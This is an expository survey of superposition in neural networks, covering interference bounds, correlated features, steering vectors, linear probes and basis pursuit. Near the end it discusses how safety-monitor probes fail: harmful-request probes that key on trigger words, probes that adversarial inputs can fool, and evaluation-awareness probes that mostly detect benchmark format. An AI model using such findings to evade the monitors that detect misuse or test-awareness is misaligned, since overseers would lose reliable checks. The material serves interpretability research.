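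Changing the activations along some of these directions changes the model's behavior, which is better evidence that those particular features are real. But establishing superposition by counting features would require such evidence for more features than there are dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

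### Looking for the toy model's side effects

Researchers can also look for side effects of superposition without listing the features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) compares transformers with a toy model that has five dimensions. In the toy model, the sign of one coordinate gives between 0.043 and 0.071 bits of information about the sign of another. In real transformers, it gives less than 0.006 bits. The paper suggests that real transformers are not short of space in the way the toy model is, but it doesn't claim to refute superposition.

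One proposal is that a feature corresponds to a pattern of signs on a few coordinates. LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, which allow about 34 million patterns that use just two. Many of these patterns share coordinates, so this would still be a way to store more features than dimensions. The low figure for real transformers is also hard to interpret, because if thousands of features each spread over thousands of coordinates in effectively random directions, any two coordinates could be almost independent even though the features overlap.

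Superposition should also make a network vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes designed to cause an error. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with the same readout, so that their interference adds up. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) finds that changing either superposition or robustness changes the other in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions.

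Shi and colleagues describe a test by Stevinson and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to real networks. In small classifiers with synthetic data, attacks closely followed the direction that interference predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the learned directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, attacks matched the pattern of interference more closely when the layer before the classifier was narrower. These results show that overlap can affect behaviour when a layer is too narrow. They don't establish that the layers in ordinary language models are too narrow, and some explanations of adversarial examples don't involve superposition.

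### Counting features in a real network

The most direct test would be to count the features a layer stores and compare the total with its number of dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* notes that an exact count requires knowing the true features, which is possible only in toy models. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes an estimate based on sparse autoencoders, but any errors in the autoencoders carry over to such an estimate. One count of this kind, by Bereska and colleagues, sometimes rose when networks became more robust to attacks, whereas the toy experiments had found less superposition in more robust networks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two measures define the number of features differently, and the choice of definition can affect the result.

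Shi and colleagues propose counting only the overlapping features whose values a single decoder can recover to within a stated error, then dividing that count by the number of dimensions. They call the result the *packing degree*. A value above 1 means the layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. In the two-feature example, the packing degree is 2 for a ReLU decoder when the features are rare enough, but 0 for a linear decoder if the allowed error is below half the variance. The definition assumes the representation vectors are known, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate them first.

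## How much interference a linear readout can bear

Superposition is only useful if later layers, or researchers, can still read the features. To see when a dot product is enough to read them, assume that the features are independent, that we know every representation vector, and that each vector has length 1 and serves as its own probe. The interference in a reading then depends on the size of the dot products between different vectors and on how they add up.

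### Room for nearly orthogonal vectors

At most d vectors can be at right angles to each other in d dimensions, but far more fit if we allow small dot products. To find the typical size of the dot product of two random unit vectors, we can rotate the space so that one of them points along the first axis. The dot product is then the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and the dot product has a typical size of 1/√d.

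Values much larger than this are very rare. Garg and colleagues use random vectors whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, so the dot product of two vectors is an average of d random signs. The chance that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). A set of m vectors has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair's dot product exceeds μ in size is at most m² exp(−dμ²/2). If this bound is below 1, some set of m vectors must have every pair's dot product within μ of zero. Such a set is called *μ-incoherent*.

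This argument guarantees room for about exp(dμ²/4) vectors. In 4,096 dimensions, this is about 28,000 vectors for μ = 0.1 and about 6 × 10^17 for μ = 0.2. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the guaranteed number, so 8,192 dimensions have room for at least 780 million vectors with μ = 0.1.

Elhage and colleagues cite a more general result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, as a reason to find superposition plausible. By this lemma, a linear map can take any m points into a space of roughly (log m)/ε² dimensions while preserving the distance between any two of them to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Applying the lemma to the origin and m orthogonal unit vectors gives m nearly orthogonal vectors in the smaller space.

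Small dot products between feature directions don't guarantee an accurate readout, because many features can interfere at once. If 100 active features each add 0.1 to the readout of another feature, the interference totals 10, while that feature would add only 1 if it were present.

### A typical input

On most inputs, the contributions largely cancel, because about half are positive and half negative. If k features are active at 1 and their vectors are random, each contributes interference with variance 1/d. The total has variance k/d, so its standard deviation, √(k/d), grows with the square root of k. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the vectors have normally distributed entries, the readings of the inactive features are exactly independent and normally distributed, given the length of the activation vector.

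Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million features, of which 100 are active. The standard deviation of the interference is then 0.156. If we count a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5, an inactive feature's reading has to be 3.2 standard deviations above zero to cause a false detection. This happens to about 0.07% of inactive features. A single probe for French would look excellent, with 99.9% accuracy on a test set where half the texts are French.

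Reading all million features on one input, however, gives about 690 false detections along with the 100 true ones, so only about one in eight detected features is present. A single probe can have the same problem if its feature is rare. On average, each of these features is active on one input in 10,000, so its probe gives about seven false detections for every true one, which a balanced test set would not show.

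The number of false detections rises very quickly with the number of active features:

| Active features, k | Standard deviation of interference | False detections per input at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.078 | 0.00008 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 690 |
| 200 | 0.221 | 11,800 |

With 25 active features, there is about one false detection in 13,000 inputs.

With 100 active features, raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false detections to about four but misses about three of the active features. The formula that Li and colleagues derive for the best threshold also gives about 0.7 here. The best threshold is above the midpoint because inactive features far outnumber active ones, and the largest errors among a million readings are bigger than the largest among 100.

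Garg and colleagues note that the next layer applies only as many probes as it has neurons, so the network doesn't read a million features at once. If that layer had 16,000 neurons with a threshold of 0.5, each reading a different inactive feature, about 11 would misfire. The larger count across all million features matters to researchers who want to list every active feature.

Features often differ in strength, and the standard deviation of the interference is then √(Σ z_j²/d), so 100 features at 0.5 interfere as much as 25 features at 1. Halving the strength of every feature doesn't make them easier to read, because it halves their own readings along with the interference. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that rescaling the whole activation vector to a standard length doesn't help, for the same reason. A weak feature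 is hard to read among strong ones. With 100 other features active at 1, a feature at 0.3 raises its reading by less than two standard deviations.

Other noise in the activations reduces the amount of interference a linear readout can tolerate, because its variance adds to that of the interference. In this example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.135 in every coordinate would add as much variance to the readout as 75 extra active features.

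### When the worst features are active together

These estimates assume that the active features have no special relation to the probe. Among a million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the 100 with the largest dot products with a given probe average about 0.06. If those 100 features were active, the probe would give a reading of about 6 even if its own feature were absent. Their contributions all have the same sign and don't cancel, so the interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k.

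Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to rule out such failures. They require every reading to be within ε of the true value on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. If k is 10 and m is a million, there are about 3 × 10^53 possible sets of ten active features, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

They prove two bounds, both up to a constant factor that depends on ε:

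- k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout.
- Any linear readout needs at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, whatever vectors and probes it uses.

If readouts don't have to be linear, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, according to classical results in *compressed sensing*, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The recovery method searches for a sparse set of feature values that would produce the observed activations. Using dot products instead raises the number of dimensions needed from roughly k to roughly k².

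The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses the nearly orthogonal vectors described above:

1. Use each representation vector as its own probe, and choose the vectors so that every pair has a dot product below μ = ε/k in size.
2. At most k features interfere with any reading, and each contributes less than ε/k, so the total error is below ε even if they all push the same way.
3. Random vectors have this property with probability at least 1 − δ if d = (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

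For k = 10, a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, μ is 0.05 and 2/μ² is 800. The formula gives about 22,100 dimensions plus 800 ln(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability that the random choice of vectors fails. Allowing a 1% chance of failure adds about 3,700 dimensions. If we only want to know that suitable vectors exist, we can set δ as close to 1 as we like, which brings the extra term close to zero.

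This guarantee requires many dimensions. With the same million features and allowed error, 4,096 dimensions are enough for only four active features. For 100 active features, the formula gives 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give every feature its own.

A different choice of vectors might do somewhat better, but the lower bound limits how much. It would be natural to try to prove it by showing that some representation vectors must overlap. That isn't enough, because, as their Proposition 9 shows, probes can work even when the representation vectors are strongly correlated. Garg and colleagues instead study the matrix B^T A, whose entries are the responses of every probe to every feature:

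1. The diagonal entries are close to 1, because each probe has to respond to its own feature. The rank of the matrix is at most d.
2. A theorem by Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. (Rescaling the rows makes the diagonal entries exactly 1.) So if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. For a million features and k = 10, a group of about 24,400 is large enough.
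3. Draw a graph that links every two features that interfere this much. Every large group contains a link, so by Turán's theorem, a standard result on how many links a graph can have, the graph must contain a great many links. Some probe must then respond too strongly to at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If those k features are active, the error exceeds ε, which contradicts the requirement.

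For k = 10, step 3 finds a probe with 20 interfering features, and step 4 picks ten of them that push its reading in the same direction. The proof doesn't specify the constant in the lower bound, so it doesn't give a minimum number of dimensions for this example. The allowed error of 0.5 is well above the threshold of about 0.07 that the proof requires here.

### Guarantees for most inputs

A network may not need its readouts to work on every combination of features. Vompa fixes the set of active features before drawing the random vectors, and requires the readings to be right with high probability. For one probe, the chance that interference exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k). Adding up this chance for all m features and setting the total to δ gives

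d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The number of dimensions is now proportional to k instead of k². For k = 10, a million features, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,500 dimensions are enough.

The saving comes entirely from the weaker guarantee. A set of vectors that works for nearly all inputs can still fail badly on a few, and δ is the chance of failure averaged over random choices of the vectors. Vompa checked the theory by simulating up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. As failures became rarer, their frequency approached an estimate based on the normal distribution. But the simulated vectors were random, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

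Li and colleagues find the number of dimensions at which a threshold readout goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success. They count a readout as successful only if it classifies every feature correctly on a random input. A threshold of 0.5 requires about 8k ln m dimensions, and the best threshold requires about k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))². The table compares these results for a million features. Its last row uses 2k ln(m/k), which Li and colleagues cite from earlier work on nonlinear recovery.

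| Readout | Success required | Dimensions, k = 10 | Dimensions, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot products, error below 0.5 | Every input (Garg and colleagues) | 22,000 | 2.2 million |
| Dot products, error below 0.5 | A given input, with 99% probability (Vompa) | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | A random input, almost certainly (Li and colleagues) | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| Best threshold | A random input, almost certainly (Li and colleagues) | 550 | 6,900 |
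| Nonlinear recovery | A typical input with no negative values | 230 | 1,800 |

The numbers in the first two rows are sufficient but perhaps not necessary. The other three are limits for large k and m, so they are only rough guides at k = 10. Shi and colleagues observe that bounds which seem to conflict often differ in the decoder, the distribution of feature values or the permitted error. The bounds here differ in these ways too, and their figures for 100 active features range from 1,800 to 2.2 million dimensions.

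Reading combinations of features requires more dimensions than reading features one at a time. A single unit can detect "French question" by adding the French and question probes and checking whether the total is close to 2. The total is close to 1 when only one of the two features is present, so the unit has to distinguish 2 from 1 despite the combined noise of both readings. With 100 active features and the best threshold, Li and colleagues' formula gives about 21,000 dimensions for units like this to be right about every pair of features at once, three times as many as for single features.

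Ordinary text isn't chosen to maximise interference, so the guarantees for most inputs seem more relevant to everyday use of a language model. The worst-case bounds matter more for a probe that monitors for misuse, because someone may design inputs to fool it. Even then, the attacker can only activate combinations of features that some real input produces. Guarantees based on random vectors may not hold for features that tend to occur together.

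### What an activation function adds

Garg and colleagues prove that an activation function can relax the worst-case bound by at most a constant factor, even though adding a ReLU to the output in the toy model let the network store more features than it had dimensions.

Their theorem covers features that are either 0 or 1, and it no longer requires probes to recover accurate values. Each probe only needs a fixed threshold that its reading exceeds exactly when its feature is active, for every input with at most k active features. This still takes at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, when k is below √m.

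A corollary extends this to units that add a bias and apply an increasing activation function. Such a function never reverses the order of two readings. If the unit's output is positive exactly when the feature is active, every reading with the feature must be higher than every reading without it. A plain threshold would also work, so the same bound applies. Suppose interference lowers one reading to 0.6 when the feature is present and raises another to 0.7 when it is absent. A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 turns these into 0.1 and 0.2, which are still in the wrong order.

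The ReLU in the toy model has a different function. When two features are stored in opposite directions, an input with only one of them gives a false reading of −1 for the other, which the ReLU corrects to 0. However, a threshold could already tell −1 from 1 without the ReLU. The ReLU can't distinguish an input with both features from an input with neither, because the readings are 0 in both cases.

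Correcting the values still greatly reduces the squared error, which the toy model is trained to reduce. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 of a million features active, guessing 0 for everything gives a total squared error of 100. The raw dot products give about 24,400, because a million small errors add up. Even the best linear readout can remove only about 0.4% of the variance in the features, the ratio of dimensions to features. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading, applying a ReLU and doubling the result cuts the total squared error to about 19.

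All 690 false detections remain after this step, but their average output is only 0.08. A network can therefore have a low squared error and still give a small positive output for hundreds of features that aren't present.

The corollary covers only a single layer of such units, each applying an increasing function to its own reading. Several layers could compare readings and correct them. Garg and colleagues leave decoders such as two-layer networks to future work.

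### Exponential or linear growth

Garg and colleagues conclude that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues conclude that in their toy model it is "linear in m", where m is the number of dimensions. Both are right, because they hold different things fixed as the number of features grows.

Garg and colleagues fix k, the number of features active at once. With k = 10 and an allowed error of 0.5, their construction stores about exp(d/1,600) features in d dimensions, so the number of features doubles with every 1,100 extra dimensions.

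Elhage and colleagues instead fix p, the probability that each feature is active. About k = pm features are then active at once, so doubling the number of features also doubles k. They show that if the toy model reconstructs every sparse input closely enough, and its compression roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors, it could serve as part of a compressed-sensing algorithm. It must therefore obey the lower bound for such algorithms, which is k log(m/k) dimensions up to a constant factor. Substituting k = pm gives

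pm log(1/p),

which is proportional to m. Leaving aside the constant, this allows at most about 22 features per dimension if each is active on 1% of inputs, and about 1,100 if each is active on 0.01%. Their trained networks followed the same pattern, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned.

When p is fixed, the number of dimensions a linear readout needs in the worst case grows even faster, because it depends on k². If each feature is active on one input in 10,000 and the allowed error is 0.5, the construction needs more dimensions than features once there are about half a million features.

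Real features probably fit neither assumption exactly. If a model learns increasingly obscure facts, the new features may be much rarer than the old ones. Adding a million features that are each active on one input in ten million raises the average number of active features by only 0.1. The number of features could then grow much faster than the number of dimensions, as it does when k is fixed.

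## How correlated features distort the directions that are found

The calculations so far have mostly treated features as independent, but real features often occur together. For example, a French text is more likely than an English one to mention France. Such correlations influence where a network places its representation vectors. They can also distort researchers' estimates of those vectors from activations, even when the vectors are orthogonal.

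### Where the toy model places correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained versions of their toy model on features that came in sets. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all zero, and each active feature had its own random value. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

With two dimensions and two pairs of features, the model placed the features of each pair at right angles when they were correlated and in opposite directions when they were anticorrelated. With three correlated pairs, the six features formed a hexagon, with the features of each pair next to each other. The model doesn't arrange six independent features this way.

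The earlier case of two features in one dimension helps explain these choices. The table gives the expected squared error when each feature is active on 10% of inputs and both are equally important. The last row shows McGrath's averaging solution, in which both features have a weight of 1/√2.

| Arrangement | Never active together | Independent | Always active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
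| Opposite directions | 0 | 0.003 | 0.033 |
| Same direction | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

Storing two features in opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, so it is ideal for features that never occur together. If they always occur together, this is slightly worse than dropping one of them. Merging the two features is best in that case, because the network then loses only the difference between their values.

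Elhage and colleagues observed such merging in the model with three correlated pairs. When each pair was active on less than about 5% of inputs, the model represented all six features separately. As the pairs became more common, it merged the two features in one pair, then in two pairs, and at around 25% to 50%, in all three. The direction of a merged pair is its first principal component. Once a pair is merged, no probe can recover its two features separately.

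A larger model represented 20 features in ten dimensions. The features formed two sets of ten, and those in the same set were correlated. Features within each set were nearly orthogonal, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. Elhage and colleagues call this a *local almost-orthogonal basis*. If real networks have the same structure, a researcher who looks only at, say, legal texts might find hardly any interference among the features that occur there. PCA and other methods that normally fail under superposition could then work on those texts.

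Elhage and colleagues don't think this is enough for claims about safety, which have to hold for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. Interference returns when an input activates features from both sets. A direction that seems to represent a single feature in legal texts may overlap with a chess feature, and the researcher would not notice until they examined a text about both law and chess.

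### Interference that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can make the readings more accurate. In their view, the account given so far is incomplete because it treats interference only as a problem to avoid or filter out.

In the toy model, feature i contributes |a_i|² z_i to its own reading, which is too little if its vector is shorter than 1. Interference from other features can make up the difference. Suppose two features always have the same value z, and the network stores both in one dimension, each with a weight of 1/√2. Each feature contributes z/2 to its own reading, and interference from the other contributes the remaining z/2. Both readings are correct, although both vectors are shorter than 1.

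The same thing can happen with many features. If correlations confine the m feature values, measured from their averages, to a d-dimensional subspace, a linear network with d dimensions can reconstruct them all exactly. Each feature then contributes |a_i|² z_i to its own reading, and interference from the other features supplies the remaining (1 − |a_i|²) z_i. Real data only come close to such a subspace, so some harmful interference remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it.

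This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the representation vectors add up to d, compared with about m when the network gives every feature a vector of length 1 and relies on the ReLU. *Weight decay*, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours helpful interference.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on real word correlations. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They trained the toy model to compress and reconstruct about 1.6 million such inputs. Each word is a feature, so the true features are known, as in the original toy model. The features are now correlated as they are in real text.

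With 200 dimensions, the representation vectors formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, because months that are close in the calendar appear together more often. No two of these vectors were orthogonal, yet a linear decoder explained 98% of the variance in the months' values. Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models, and the standard picture of superposition did not predict them.

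The vector for "Christmas" was near the vectors for the months that the word tends to occur with. When "December" and "Christmas" appeared together, interference from "December" correctly raised the reading for "Christmas". When all twelve months appeared, as they might in a calendar, their contributions to that reading nearly cancelled out.

The word "Beatles" depended even more on its context. The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only active word, but on ordinary text the reconstruction explained more than half of the word's variance. In 81% of the held-out samples that contained "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. Their interference was therefore more than noise, which would have made the word easiest to read on its own.

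The number of available dimensions seems to explain why these results appear to conflict with the finding that the toy model places correlated features at right angles. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues gave the network 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Frequency and correlation also matter. As the researchers enlarged the models trained on text, the months became orthogonal while Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

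The older account still applies to many features. In one model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder was enough for the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a theory of when each mechanism dominates, and a word-counting autoencoder is much simpler than a language model. Correlations don't explain every regular shape, because networks that learn modular addition form circles even when no pair of inputs is correlated.

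Helpful interference depends on the correlations staying the same. A passage that names the members of the Beatles but not the band still raises the reading for "Beatles", and only the negative bias and the ReLU prevent a false detection. A researcher who used the representation vector as a linear probe would not have that protection.

### What a difference of means measures

Researchers seldom know the representation vectors and have to estimate them. A common method is to average the activations of inputs with a feature, average those of inputs without it, and subtract. Since the activation vector is a sum of feature values times representation vectors, the difference is

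v = Σ_j (mean of z_j when feature i is present − mean of z_j when it is absent) a_j.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) derives this sum for a layer in superposition. If feature i is either 0 or 1, its own term is a_i. A feature that is equally common in both groups adds nothing, no matter how much its vector overlaps with a_i. So with enough data, superposition alone doesn't bias the estimate, but correlation between features does, even if all the vectors are orthogonal.

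For example, let feature 1 be "the text is in French" and feature 2 be "the text mentions France", with orthogonal representation vectors of length 1. Suppose 80% of the French texts mention France but only 10% of the others do. The difference of means is then

v = a_1 + (0.8 − 0.1) a_2 = a_1 + 0.7 a_2,

which is 35 degrees away from a_1. Anyone who steers with this vector also adds 0.7 units of "mentions France" for every unit of "French".

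The error is hard to notice when testing v as a probe. The table compares v with the correct direction, assuming noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction, equal numbers of French and non-French texts, and a threshold halfway between the two groups' average readings in the original data.

| Test data | Accuracy of v | Accuracy of a_1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlation as in the original data | 94% | 95% |
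| Half of each group mentions France | 82% | 95% |
| Only texts that aren't French mention France | 66% | 95% |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on data like the original, because mentioning France is evidence that a text is French. The difference appears only when the correlation changes.

### Chance differences and steering

Even independent features rarely have exactly equal means in two finite samples. These chance differences add many small errors to v, which matter most when the true difference between the groups is small compared with the variation within them.

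Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the two groups. They computed steering vectors for six instruction-tuned language models on 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for desired and undesired answers to the same multiple-choice question. They then measured *steerability*, how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rises as one adds more of the vector.

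Steering worked better where the signal-to-noise ratio was higher, with a correlation of 0.76. Controlling for either the dataset or the layer lowered the correlation to 0.74. How consistently the individual pairs of answers pointed along v predicted steering success nearly as well, but the number of dimensions that the differences occupied predicted it poorly.

To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated layers in superposition, where they knew the true direction. The layers had 512 to 5,120 dimensions, up to 100 times as many features as dimensions, and 20 to 120 active background features. Across 6,000 runs, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine similarity between v and the true direction, but only −0.33 with the number of active features. The ratio was unrelated to the largest overlap between feature vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that steering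 works to the extent that v recovers the true direction.

Sampling error should produce this link to recovery. If the groups are independent samples of n examples each, noise makes up about 1/(n × ratio) of the squared length of v. With the 400 pairs used in the simulation, a ratio of 0.01 would make about a quarter of the squared length noise and give a cosine similarity of 0.87. At a ratio of 0.005, half would be noise and the similarity would be 0.71.

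But the simulation drew the background features independently of the two groups, so it didn't include correlated features. A correlated feature can raise the signal-to-noise ratio while moving the direction away from the intended feature's. In the French example, if 45% of both groups mention France, the ratio is 1.2 and v points along a_1. With the original 80% and 10%, the ratio doubles to 2.4, but the cosine similarity between v and a_1 falls to 0.82. A high ratio suggests that more data would not change v much, but not that v represents only the intended feature.

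The language-model results don't settle this either, because they are correlations, as Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge. A steering vector can be effective at changing multiple-choice answers because it includes a correlated feature that also affects them.

### When regression corrects the direction

A regression probe can do better than a difference of means because it also accounts for how activations vary within each group. Some French texts mention France and some don't, so their activations are spread along a_2. Regression gives less weight to directions with a large spread. Pham and colleagues note that the difference of means matches the direction of the best linear separator, in Fisher's classical sense, when the spread within groups is the same in every direction.

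With equally large groups and noise of standard deviation σ, least-squares regression in the French example gives the direction

a_1 + (0.7σ²/(σ² + 0.125)) a_2,

where 0.125 is the average variance of feature 2 within the groups.

| Noise σ | Error of the regression probe | Error of the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 35° |
| 0.1 | 3° | 35° |
| 0.3 | 16° | 35° |
| 1 | 32° | 35° |

Without noise, a probe along a_1 makes no errors, so regression finds it despite the correlation. With noise, the French reading is uncertain, so regression also uses mentions of France as evidence. This improves predictions on similar data but gives a worse estimate of the French direction.

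The two methods also estimate different vectors when representation vectors overlap. If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of means estimates the representation vector a_i, whereas regression without noise gives the dual probe b_i.

Regression can't separate two features that always occur together in the training data. If every French text in the data mentions France and no other text does, the probes a_1, a_2 and (a_1 + a_2)/2 all give the right answer on every example, and more examples of the same kind would not help.

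A similar problem arises when there are too few examples. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 images with each object and 50 without it. The activations had far more dimensions than there were images, and for every object a linear probe could separate the training images perfectly. Many directions fit such data equally well, so the one found depends partly on the optimisation algorithm.

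To find a few neurons that carry a feature, some researchers train a probe with an L1 penalty, which keeps most of the probe's weights at zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites Zou and Hastie's result that this kind of regression selects arbitrarily among correlated inputs. If several neurons rise and fall together, the probe may select one and ignore the rest, and it could select a different one if the dataset changed slightly.

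When features are in superposition, a linear probe can't remove all the interference between them, so regression removes the part that causes the most error on the training data. The probe can still overlap heavily with a feature that is rare in that data, and it will then make errors on data where that feature is common.

### Probes that follow a correlated feature

Much of a probe's accuracy may come from correlated features. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by training probes without any examples of the target object. For each object, such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe and collected 50 images that it wrongly classified as containing a horse. They then trained a second probe to separate these images from other images without horses.

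The second kind of probe detected the real objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes for an object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the similarity between an object's two probes results from the method, because the researchers chose the images for their high readings on the first probe. The 74% accuracy is still striking, since the second probe can only have learned things that tend to accompany or resemble the object.

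Probes intended as safety monitors can have the same weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for harmful requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Once the researchers controlled for these patterns, the probes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones poorly.

The clearest test is to break a suspected correlation deliberately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions have a distinctive format, such as multiple choice, so a probe could learn the format instead.

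Devbunova trained a probe in the usual way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the probe classified as tests at layer 24. Devbunova trained the second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label.

| Prompts | Usual training | Format separated from label |
|---|---|---|
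| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe had learned almost nothing but the format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect on it. The second probe did much better. Such balancing probably helps because a feature that is equally common in both groups has the same mean in each, so it drops out of the sum in the formula for the difference of means.

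However, balancing removes only the correlations a researcher thinks of. The conversational test prompts came from a different dialogue dataset than the user requests, and the second probe was tested on held-out prompts from the same sources, so it may have partly learned to recognise the sources. The study also covers only one model.

Keeping the task text identical doesn't solve the problem either, as Noël (2026) found for the same kind of probe in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and placed the same tasks in each of the 36 pairs. For each pair, Noël used the difference of means to get a direction for "being tested" in each of ten language models.

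Directions computed from the same combination on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings. The rest came mostly from the particular phrases. The phrases in the two groups differ in many ways besides whether they announce a test, and each of those differences adds its own term to v.

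The choice of wording could even reverse a conclusion. When Noël changed only the words that suggested ordinary use, the correlation between model size and probe score across four Qwen2.5 models ranged from −0.82 to +0.94. Adding more tasks didn't help, because a single task already gave nearly the same direction for a given wording. Using many wordings made comparisons between models more reliable, because differences specific to one wording tend to average out, but any correlated feature that all the wordings share would remain.

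## Recovering features with nonlinear methods

The methods so far read each feature with one dot product, sometimes followed by a ReLU or a threshold. When features overlap, a method that uses all the readings together can recover more of them.

The features for French, questions and dogs again have representation vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each vector is also the probe for its feature, and each feature is either 0 or 1. The table compares the raw readings with readings corrected in two ways.

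| Active features | Dot products | After a ReLU | Smallest non-negative combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French, question | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

As in the toy model, the ReLU corrects only the first row. To get the last column, we look for feature values that could have produced the activation vector. Since the three vectors add up to zero, adding the same amount t to all three values leaves the activation vector unchanged. The candidates for a French question are therefore (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If values can't be negative, the candidate with the smallest total has t = 0, which gives the correct answer. No method can correct the third row.

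If each feature is independently present in 10% of texts, the best linear readout explains 67% of the variance in each feature. The ReLU explains 94%, and the smallest non-negative combination explains 99%.

### Basis pursuit

The last column is a simple case of *basis pursuit*. Among all lists of feature values z′ that satisfy Az′ = f, basis pursuit finds the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Garg and colleagues state the classical result behind the k log(m/k) bound on dimensions, which is that with suitable representation vectors, basis pursuit recovers the exact feature values for every input with at most k active features.

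The aim is to find the list with the fewest nonzero values, but a direct search might have to try every possible set of active features. Minimising the sum of absolute values is much easier and tends to give sparse answers. Along the line (1 + t, 1 + t, t), for example, the sum changes slope only where one of the values is zero, so its minimum is at a point where at least one feature is absent.

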